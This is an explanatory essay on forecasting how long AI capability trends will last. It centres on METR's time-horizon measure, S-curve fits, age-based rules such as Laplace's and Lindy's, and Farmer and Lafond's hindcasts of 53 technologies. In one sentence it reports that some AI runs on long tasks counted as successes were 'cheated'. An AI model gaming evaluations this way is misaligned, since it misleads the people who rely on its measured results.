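# Using the track records of other technologies to judge how long AI trends will last

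## The case for looking at other technologies

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by assuming that its past trend will continue. AI forecasters rely on it heavily because several measures of AI capabilities have grown by a roughly constant factor each year. The best known comes from METR, a research non-profit, which estimates the length of software task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured in hours of skilled human work. That length has doubled every few months since 2019. Anyone using this trend to forecast AI capabilities in 2028 or 2030 has to judge how much longer the doubling will continue.

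Small differences in how long a trend is assumed to last lead to large differences in the forecast. Suppose an AI system can handle tasks that take 16 hours. If that length doubles every four months, it will reach about 8,200 hours after three years, or four years of full-time work. If the pace holds for only one year and then slows to one doubling a year, the length after three years will be 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The two forecasts agree on everything up to today and on the next twelve months, but differ by a factor of sixteen after three years.

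AI's record covers only a few years. Other technologies have longer records, and in many cases people already know how the trend ended. One proposal is therefore to find out how long steady trends in those technologies lasted and use that as the starting point for the AI forecast.

### The vocabulary

An *exponential trend* is growth or decline by a constant factor per unit of time. For example, a quantity that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8. On a *logarithmic scale*, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 hours to 100. An exponential trend is a straight line on this scale. If a quantity y starts at y₀ and grows as y = y₀ · e^(μt), then ln y = ln y₀ + μt, and μ is the slope of the line.

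Real data fluctuate around their trend line. The *drift* is the average yearly change in the logarithm, or the slope of that line. A quantity that doubles once a year has a drift of ln 2, or 0.69. One that doubles every seven months has a drift of 1.19 and grows 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every four months has a drift of 2.08 and grows eightfold a year.

A *trend break* is a lasting change in the drift. It can be a slowdown, a stop or an acceleration, and AI may be a case of acceleration. METR spent eleven weeks investigating AI research at the developer Anthropic. It found that an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (November 2026).

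The remaining terms come from general forecasting. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable cases. If 12 of 60 trends broke within ten years, the base rate of a break within ten years is 20%. The *reference class* is the set of cases used to calculate the base rate, here the 60 trends. A different set could give a different rate. A *prior* is the set of probabilities a forecaster assigns before considering data on the case at hand. For example, a doctor who knows that one in a hundred patients has a certain disease starts from a 1% probability before reading a patient's test result.

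### METR's time horizon

The *time horizon* measures an AI system's ability in units of human working time. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks against the clock, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to length. In the original version the curve has the form

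log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(task length),

with α and β fitted separately for each system. The chance of success is one half where the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

David Rein, a co-author of the original paper, gave examples of the tasks in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. A person needs a few seconds to say which of several files probably holds a password, and a few minutes to write a short script that processes a small table of data. An engineer needs about eight hours to repair a neural network with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words).

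A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

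Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, with signs of a faster pace from 2024 on. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes at the end of that year. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from successive versions of the task set, so small differences between them mean little. The chart in that form ended in May 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at "at least 16 hours".

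That last figure is a lower bound. On the day it added Mythos, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of those tasks are long. Of the 228 tasks in the suite behind the chart, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had times for only 5 of those 31 from people who had done them. The other 26 lengths are estimates. Statistical details also begin to matter more as systems succeed at nearly everything in the suite. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less.

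METR published its next round of evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still follow an exponential path, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff found none of them useful. The same account says the doubling time on the earlier chart was four months.

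The slope of a trend matters more than its exact level for judging how long the trend will last, and the slope also seems more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, though the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could also be wrong.

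Newspapers have compared METR's chart of AI time horizons to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But transistors can be counted, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in step with the logarithm of human time, so the problem affects the older part of the chart more than the recent part. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

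Performance at real work is lower than on benchmarks. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart describes benchmarks, and that data from inside the AI companies show far shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his claim that horizons are shorter. In October 2026 its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The same data are less clear about how fast horizons are growing. Naam finds slow growth in the length of task that agents complete with 80% success. Yet the agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than at two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%), so the length of task they could manage at those modest success rates had roughly doubled, or more, in seven months.

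### The argument in five premises

The case for bringing in other technologies runs as follows.

1. AI series are short. METR's begins in 2019 with GPT-2, and the faster pace that many forecasters now project forward dates only from about 2024.
2. A series that has been straight so far fits both a long continuation and an early bend.
3. Every extrapolation therefore assumes something about how often such lines bend, whether or not the forecaster states it.
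4. Other technologies supply observed frequencies. Their trends have had time to continue, slow down or stop, and someone can count how many did each.
5. So the prior for AI should come from those frequencies, and AI's own data should then adjust it.

A straight stretch on a log scale does little to distinguish exponential growth from the early part of an S-curve. The usual formula for an S-curve is y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the date at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, this is almost exactly an exponential with rate r. The curve falls below that exponential by a fraction y/K, so a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential path. METR's upper confidence bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, even after METR had added more long tasks, so a 10%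 shortfall in the newest system would be too small to detect. For the same reason, METR notes, small changes in early data can move the fitted ceiling to almost any value, which is partly why published curve fits disagree.

The hidden assumption about bends can be expressed as a *hazard rate*, the probability per year that a trend which has lasted so far breaks. A forecaster who extends a straight line to 2031 without allowing for any doubt has assumed a hazard rate of zero. At a constant rate of 5% a year, a trend has a 77% chance of lasting another five years. At 20% a year, the chance is 33%.

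AI's record helps only a little in choosing between such rates. Seven years without a break are about 3.3 times as probable under a 5% hazard as under a 20% one, and only about 1.5 times as probable under 5% as under 10%. If the faster pace since 2024 counts as a break, the record does not contain seven unbroken years. With so little data, the forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's starting point, and the dispute is over where that starting point should come from.

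### Three answers

Some people forecast AI progress by extending its own trend. METR fits an exponential to its data because, for systems up to March 2025, that curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, and because it had seen no evidence of a slowdown. This approach requires no view about other technologies, but it does require a reason to think that the next few years will resemble the last few, and Rein himself told AXRP that there are "big questions" about how well the trend will continue. A simpler version ignores the shape of the trend and considers only its age, assuming that a trend of unknown cause should last about as long again as it already has.

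Others would rather model the causes of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that the best way to predict how long a trend will run is to understand the process that generates it. One can forecast an epidemic from how fast the infection spreads, how often people recover and how many are still susceptible. A good engineer could have estimated in advance the top speed that a given type of aircraft engine would reach. For AI, the corresponding quantities include the money available for data centres, how fast algorithms improve and how much AI systems speed up AI research. The AI Futures Model is a forecast of this kind, and a METR researcher published a simplified version of it in February 2026 (METR, 2026). But some of the causes are poorly understood. Astral Codex Ten's list of unknowns includes why scaling laws hold at all. These laws relate a model's performance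 to the computing power and data used to train it.

The remaining approach is to take a prior from other technologies. A forecaster collects many series of cost or performance, counts how often and how sharply their trends broke, and at first treats AI as one more member of the group. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate using AI's own measurements, by an amount that depends on how noisy they are and how much the other technologies differ from one another. This approach can be combined with the other two, since AI's own trend still enters as data, and someone who knows that a particular input is about to run out can raise the hazard rate for that year.

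The main objection is that a forecaster who groups AI with transistors and solar panels has already judged that AI resembles them. Extrapolation was attractive because it seemed to make such analogies unnecessary. If AI differs from those technologies in whatever determines how long a trend lasts, even a large collection of their histories could give the wrong prior.

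## What AI's own record says about how long its trends will last

The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a bend in METR's chart would take a long time to become visible. People who doubt that AI progress will stay exponential often look for one there.

### How far an S-curve falls below an exponential

Take the logistic curve from the previous section, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), and let f = y/K be the share of the ceiling that it has reached. The exponential that matches its early part is E = K · e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing y by E gives 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))), which is the same as 1 − f. So

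y = (1 − f) · E.

Even at half its ceiling, a logistic is below the exponential by only a factor of two. The growth rate falls in the same proportion, from r to r(1 − f). For a trend that doubles every four months early on, this gives:

| Share of ceiling reached | Compared with the exponential | Current doubling time | Distance from the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% lower | 4.0 months | 27 months before |
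| 10% | 10% lower | 4.4 months | 13 months before |
| 25% | 25% lower | 5.3 months | 6 months before |
| 50% | 50% lower | 8 months | at the halfway point |
| 75% | 75% lower | 16 months | 6 months after |
| 90% | 90% lower | 40 months | 13 months after |

The curve reaches its *inflection point* at half the ceiling, after which the gain per month, measured in hours rather than per cent, begins to fall. Between thirteen months before that point and thirteen months after it, the doubling time rises from 4.4 months to more than three years. A forecaster who waits for a clear slowdown in the data may therefore get very little warning.

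METR's estimates are too imprecise to reveal a 10% shortfall, and they could miss a much larger one. In January 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729, so a system could fall more than 40% short of an exponential forecast and still be within the margin of error. METR (2026) explained in a note on the measure's limitations that errors of about a factor of two in each direction have been normal for the chart, and they are larger for recent systems. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more exact, since an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every system's horizon.

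A forecaster also has to know which exponential trend a new system should follow. METR's current fit gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That interval allows a fivefold to elevenfold rise over one year. The starting date matters even more. In January 2026, METR's doubling time was 196 days for a fit starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024. These imply 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold and 17-fold rises over a year.

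Cheating is another source of error in the longest time horizons. Metavert notes that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. Counting cheated runs as successes inflates the horizons of the newest systems most, so it could hide a slowdown.

An S-curve fitted to early data gives an unreliable estimate of the ceiling, because small measurement errors can change the estimate greatly. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a logistic curve has three unknowns, so three perfect measurements would determine it completely. Suppose the horizon is 1 hour, then 8 hours a year later, then about 64 hours a year after that. If the last figure is exactly 64, the growth is exponential and there is no ceiling. If it is 5% lower, the ceiling is about 930 hours. At 10% lower the ceiling is about 440 hours,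 and at half of 64 it is 50 hours. No logistic fits a figure above 64. Errors of the size that METR reports would therefore allow anything from a nearby ceiling to no ceiling. Statisticians call this problem *non-identifiability*. A comment under *Maths writer/cowritter needed* explains that before the inflection point, a change in the ceiling hardly moves the curve.

### A bend in June 2025?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data had already passed the inflection point. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 systems, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

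The results depend heavily on what each group fitted its curve to. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same at 5 minutes as at 5 hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, in minutes, and minimised the squared errors. METR had GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173. A curve that puts GPT-4 at 1 minute is wrong by more than a factor of five, but adds only 19 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% adds about 300. The last few systems therefore determine almost all of Ge and colleagues' fit, and the data from 2019 to 2023 have little effect. METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so the logarithm is the more natural scale.

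On the scale Ge and colleagues used, their logistic had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they had chosen the logistic's parameters to minimise that error, whereas METR had minimised errors in the logarithm. The logistic also has one more parameter, and they scored both curves on the same data they had used for the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are not fair. They say they are only showing that the exponential forecasts are fragile, not offering a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

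Later systems soon exceeded the logistic curve. METR's estimates around the inflection point ranged from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August. A logistic reaches half its ceiling at that point, so these estimates imply a ceiling of roughly 190 to 280 minutes. METR estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, with error bars wide enough that the result could still fit the curve. It then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR measured those two on a newer set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

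Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for S-curves that people had announced too early. The runners-up were the United Nations, for repeatedly predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters, for predicting year after year that solar power would level off. He chose these forecasts because they failed, so they show that the mistake happens but not how often.

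METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, also fit the newer results poorly. Extending it from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about 230 minutes in February 2026, less than a third of what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer systems are evidence against the June 2025 bend, but they support a faster trend than METR's original one.

### Progress as a product of S-curves

The more interesting part of the paper is a model of why growth might look exponential and then stop. Ge and colleagues treat an AI system's ability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger size. The other is reasoning, meaning training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In simplified notation,

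horizon = a · B(t) · (1 + c · R(t)),

where B and R are logistic curves for the base model and for reasoning, and a and c are constants. For models that do not reason, the R term is zero. Fitted to METR's data, B has its inflection point in November 2024 and R in June 2026. Reasoning took over just as the base models were levelling off, so the total kept rising.

They also prove a theorem about the general case. Let σ be a logistic with a ceiling of 1, and multiply k of them together with inflection points a distance α apart, where α is at least 2:

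f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα).

The function f is the product of the contributions of k technologies, so their growth rates add. Each technology contributes a growth rate of about 1 before its inflection point and about 0 after it, so with three technologies the total growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. As a result, f grows like e^(kx) before x = 0, roughly follows exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²) until the last inflection point, and then stays between ¼ and 1.

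In the theorem's version, growth can only slow down, because every technology is present from the start and each one eventually stops contributing. METR's trend, however, has sped up since 2024. The fitted model can allow for that because reasoning enters as 1 + c · R, which can raise the growth rate as R climbs from almost nothing. But the model ends in a plateau because it includes only two technologies. If a third is added in 2026, growth continues, as it did for airspeed records whenever a new kind of engine arrived. Ge and colleagues say that whether progress plateaus depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning comes along, which cannot be determined from their data.

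The model's forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. So if Claude Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours, both were too low by February. The flattening is harder to check, because METR's chart ended in May and several newer systems have no horizon on the old scale. METR's November evaluations found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a general plateau since July, but they do not show whether newer systems follow either curve.

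### Different curves, the same fit

A statistical reanalysis shows that METR's data barely favour any one shape of trend. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the results: an ordinary exponential, an accelerating curve, one that could bend either way, and one that levelled off at a ceiling. All four predicted the successes and failures about equally well, including on data left out of the fit.

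The curves give very different forecasts. The 50% horizon reaches one month of human work around September 2028 on the exponential and around November 2027 on the accelerating curve. It almost never reaches one month on the curve with a ceiling. It reaches 125 years in July 2032 on the exponential and in December 2029 on the accelerating curve. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data did not change his initial guess about that date at all.

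A METR researcher replied in the comments that data going back to 2019 would rule out some of these shapes, and guessed that the exponential and a slightly faster curve would fit best. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data, and the four scores were even closer together, although no single smooth curve fit the visible kink in 2024 well. He concluded that the choice between the shapes depends mainly on one's prior beliefs.

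Another problem with forecasting from the chart is that equal multiples of the time horizon, plotted on its vertical axis, are not equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian showed that difficulty is roughly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. The exponential growth so far does not depend on this flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI system's ability directly, without translating it into human time, and after rescaling, those abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their estimates do not use release dates, so the model does not build the trend in.

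However, a trend break on METR's scale could come from the tasks rather than from AI research. The existing tasks go up to about 30 hours of human work, and nobody knows whether difficulty rises at the same rate beyond that. If AI ability improved steadily but tasks became much harder for AI once they took a person more than a week, the time horizon would grow more slowly. If week-long and month-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard, the horizon would jump from a week to a month.

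### Rules that use only the trend's age

If the shape of the data doesn't show when a trend will end, we can make an estimate from how long the trend has lasted. The classical tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened S times in T trials, the rule gives a probability of (S + 1)/(T + 2) that it will happen in the next trial. For a trend, we can count each year as a trial and a break in the trend as the event.

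But the answer then depends on the unit of time. After ten years without an earthquake, counting in decades gives a 67% chance of another decade without one, while counting in years gives 52%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this dependence.

They start from an unknown hazard rate λ. If λ stays constant, a trend lasts t more years with probability e^(−λt). The forecaster does not know λ, so the answer has to be an average over all its possible values, and the question is how much weight each value should get. Sevilla and Erdil choose weights proportional to 1/λ, the only choice that gives the same result in years, months or seconds. For a trend that has never broken, these weights pile up without limit near λ = 0, which would make a break impossible. They therefore add one imaginary break to the record. After T years without a real one, the weight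 on each rate becomes T · e^(−λT), and

P(lasts t more years) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · T e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t) = 1 / (1 + t/T).

They get the same formula by applying Laplace's original rule to smaller and smaller slices of time.

Setting t = T gives a probability of one half, so a trend's median remaining life equals its current age. The implied hazard rate is 1/T now and falls as the trend survives. For a seven-year-old trend, the rate is 14% a year now and will be 7% if the trend lasts to 14 years.

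The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula by assuming that someone observes a trend at a random moment of its life, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last more than t further years if that share is below T/(T + t), and the probability of this is T/(T + t). There is also a 95% probability that the share is between 2.5% and 97.5%, which puts the remaining life between T/39 and 39 · T. For a trend that began seven years ago, that means between nine weeks and 273 years.

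According to the *Lindy rule*, the informal version of this formula, things last, on average, about as long again as they already have. The average here has to be the median, because the formula leaves a small chance of enormously long lives, which makes the mean infinite.

Alexander applied the rule to AI in May 2026, offering it as a default for people who do not trust detailed models of AI progress. In his example, a visitor who reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption within the hour, but one is quite likely if the last was ten minutes ago. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so the rule gives a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that it ends within another two years.

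That figure assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving to some age falls as a power of that age. The formula above is the case where the power is one. Astral Codex Ten admits that it is unclear what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. The essay is mainly meant to shift the burden of proof to people who say that AI will never reach a certain level. They should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why the age of the trend is a bad guide.

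### When did the trend begin?

The 22% figure depends almost entirely on the starting date. That date could be 2012, when deep neural networks began to win image-recognition contests; 2019, when METR's chart starts; or 2024, when the horizons began to grow faster.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of a break within 2 years | Chance of a break within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 26% |
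| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

The last row fits Alexander's own statement of the rule. He says the expected wait should equal the time since the trend last changed, and METR's doubling time changed around 2024. If the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic since October 2025 counts as another change, the trend is about a year old and has a two-in-three chance of breaking within two years.

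One can also count the 2024 change as an event instead of restarting the clock. With S breaks in a fixed period of T years, Sevilla and Erdil give the chance of no further break in the next t years as (1 + t/T)^(−(S+1)). With one break in seven years, the chance of another within the next two is about 40%. This seems better than restarting the clock or ignoring the break, because it uses the whole record. But someone still has to decide which changes in the data count as breaks.

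These probabilities cover speedups as well as slowdowns. The growth rate rose in 2024, and the rule gives no reason to expect the next change to be a slowdown. The rule also does not predict how large the change will be, since a doubling time that goes from four months to five and a complete stop both count as breaks.

The rule is also least reliable when a trend is young. One day after a bridge opens, the rule gives a 50% chance that it will fall within another day. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their imaginary break overstates the chance of early failure when there is good reason to expect a long life. They also warn against using the rule to forecast much further ahead than the record goes back. By that standard, a trend that dates from 2024 is very weak evidence about 2031.

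### Objections to judging a trend by its age

Gott's argument assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, but people wait until a trend is striking to ask how long it will last. If nobody paid attention to trends until the second half of their lives, the typical remaining life would be a third of the trend's present age instead of equal to it. A seven-year-old trend would then have a 44% chance of breaking within two years. If people noticed trends only in the first half of their lives, every one of them would have at least as long left as it had already lasted. Sevilla and Erdil start from hazard rates but face the same problem, since they point out that their imaginary break has the same effect as assuming that the observer is equally likely to look at any time. Correcting the figure would require knowing whether AI attracted attention early or late in the life of its trend, which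 is very close to knowing how long the trend will last.

Another objection is that growth runs into limits, and whether a trend has reached one depends on how far it has grown rather than on its age. The rule gives any seven-year-old trend an even chance of lasting until it is 14. That means 12 more doublings for a trend that doubles every seven months, and 21 for one that doubles every four. Twenty-one doublings would raise a 16-hour horizon to nearly 17,000 years of full-time work. The faster trend should reach a given limit sooner, but the rule gives both the same chance of lasting another seven years.

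For the same reason, measuring age in doublings changes the answer. At METR's long-run pace, the time horizon has doubled about 13 times since 2019, so the rule predicts a median of 13 more doublings. At the pace since 2024, these would take only a little over three years. Sevilla and Erdil designed their formula to give the same answer whether age is counted in months or years, but counting in doublings gives a different answer once the pace has changed.

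Alexander would reply that anyone who knows of a limit should use it. Even a rough estimate would help a great deal, because at one doubling every four months, being wrong about the limit by a factor of a thousand changes the predicted date of reaching it by only 40 months. But no one has a convincing estimate of the time horizon's limit, even to within a factor of a thousand. Limits on the money, chips and electricity that go into AI are easier to estimate.

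Some forecasters prefer a general default that leans slightly towards an early break, because all growth stops eventually and exponentials quickly reach absurd sizes. They grant that people who predict a particular turning point are often badly wrong. The age-only rule already has some of this lean, since the next year is always the most likely one for a break. For a seven-year-old trend, the chance is 12.5% in the first year and 9.7% in the second. Raising the formula for the trend's survival to a higher power would strengthen the lean. Squaring it gives a 40% chance of a break within two years, the same as adding one real break to the record.

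It is hard to say from examples whether that is too much. Alexander's cases of solar power and birth rates suggest that people expect trends to bend too early. World population suggests the reverse, because its growth rate peaked in the 1960s and a forecast that extended the exponential from then would be far too high today. Both sides can find more examples, so the disagreement is about how common each outcome is.

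The most basic objection is that ignorance does not justify a probability. Laplace's rule is exactly right for a coin drawn from an urn in which every possible bias is equally common, because the contents of the urn justify the probabilities. Nothing comparable justifies them for AI trends. Weighting hazard rates evenly, or in proportion to 1/λ, is a definite claim about which rates are likely, even though it looks neutral. If one allows every possible weighting, the same seven years are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1, so on this view the 22% is just a product of the formula.

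Anyone forecasting AI trends to 2030 still needs a hazard rate, but it need not be 22%. Sevilla and Erdil call their formula a rule of thumb and advise people to use a better prior when they have relevant information. For example, a gamma prior on the hazard rate can include such information while keeping the algebra simple.

Human lifetimes show how much this can matter. According to official life tables, a 20-year-old man in the United States has a 99.88% chance of surviving the next year. The age-only rule gives him 95%, which makes his risk of death about forty times too high. A 100-year-old woman has a 70% chance, but the rule gives her 99%, which makes her risk about thirty times too low. The tables are more accurate because they record what happened to other people at the same age. For an AI trend, the nearest equivalent would be a record of how long trends in other technologies lasted.

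## Tests of Moore-like trends on fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far the costs of technologies ended up from the costs their earlier trends predicted, rather than how long the trends lasted. For past dates in the records of 53 technologies, they forecast later costs from the data available at each date and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Such forecasts are called *hindcasts*.

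Each forecast assumed a *Moore-like law*, in which a technology's cost or performance changes exponentially with time, at a rate that can differ between technologies. The researchers do not claim that this is the best way to forecast, and Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* that no method is generally accepted as the best. But the method is simple enough to apply to every technology in the same way, which lets researchers compare its errors across technologies.

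### The data

The study began with 66 series of yearly costs, ranging from 8 to 79 years long. Most came from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. The series cover chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing.

Farmer and Lafond kept only the technologies that were clearly improving, which they judged by testing whether each series' drift was significantly below zero at the 10% level. Fifty-three series passed. The table gives the drift of some of them without its minus sign, since all these costs were falling. It also gives the *volatility*, the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the drift.

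| Technology | Years of data | Drift per year | Fall in cost per year | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 39% | 0.24 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | 0.45 | 36% | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | 30% | 0.29 |
| Photovoltaics | 34 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.05 |
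| Milk (US) | 79 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Most chemicals | 8 to 40 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 2 to 11% | 0.02 to 0.15 |

Five of the technologies have changed much faster than the rest. Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 series, and the median drift is only about 0.07. METR's time horizon, with a drift above 1, has changed faster than anything on the list.

Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. A straight-line fit across the 53 gives a volatility of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift, and accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. The few very fast technologies strongly influence the fit. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect such a relationship. They suggest that investors may be accepting more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

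The 13 series that failed the test include crude oil, petrol, cane sugar, US corn and gas pipelines, which had no clear trend. The cost of nuclear electricity rose, with a drift of 0.13. Ethanol from Brazil became about 5% cheaper a year on average, but its price changes were so erratic that 25 years of data were not enough to rule out chance.

Economists have a reason to expect that commodity prices won't follow Moore-like trends. If traders could see that coal would be much cheaper or more expensive in a few years, they would buy or sell now, and the predictable part of the change would disappear. This reasoning doesn't apply to transistors, because nobody can trade next year's design now. For coal, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found no long-term trend in the US price between 1882 and 2006.

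Many of the measurements are crude. The data are not adjusted for changes in quality, which is fine for a kilowatt-hour of electricity but not for televisions, which were much better in 2010 than in 1960. Some series record prices rather than costs. Farmer and Lafond expect that better data would make the forecasts more accurate, so they regard their results as a lower bound on how predictable technology is.

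### A random walk with drift

The usual way to fit a Moore-like law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of all the past values, as METR does with time horizons. This assumes that departures from the line are temporary, so if this year's cost is 20% above the line, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

Farmer and Lafond used a *random walk with drift* instead:

ln p(t) = ln p(t−1) + μ + n(t).

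Here p(t) is the cost in year t, μ is the drift, and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. In this model a 20% setback is permanent. The cost keeps falling at the old rate, but from a higher level. The model gave more accurate forecasts on average than the straight line, especially over short periods.

To forecast τ years ahead, one starts from the latest cost and extends the estimated drift, μ̂:

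forecast of ln p(t+τ) = ln p(t) + τ · μ̂.

The estimate μ̂ is the average of the last m yearly changes in ln p. Those changes add up to the last value minus the first, so μ̂ = [ln p(t) − ln p(t−m)] / m, and the values in between don't affect it.

New shocks can make the forecast wrong. Each year's shock has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add, so after τ years the new shocks contribute τK² to the expected squared error.

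The estimated drift is also partly wrong, because it includes the average of m past shocks. That average has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so this part contributes τ²K²/m. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two parts add:

expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m).

When the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the expected squared error is 1.2K² after one year, 30K² after ten and 100K² after twenty. Error in the estimated drift accounts for four fifths of the twenty-year figure. With 33 yearly changes, the twenty-year figure would be 32K². Drift error and new random changes contribute equally when the forecast horizon τ equals the number of yearly changes m, and drift error contributes more when the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back.

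### Shocks that carry over

Squared errors in the hindcasts turned out to be about twice as large as this formula predicts. One likely reason is that good and bad years come in runs. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting part of each shock recur in the following year:

ln p(t) = ln p(t−1) + μ + v(t) + θ · v(t−1).

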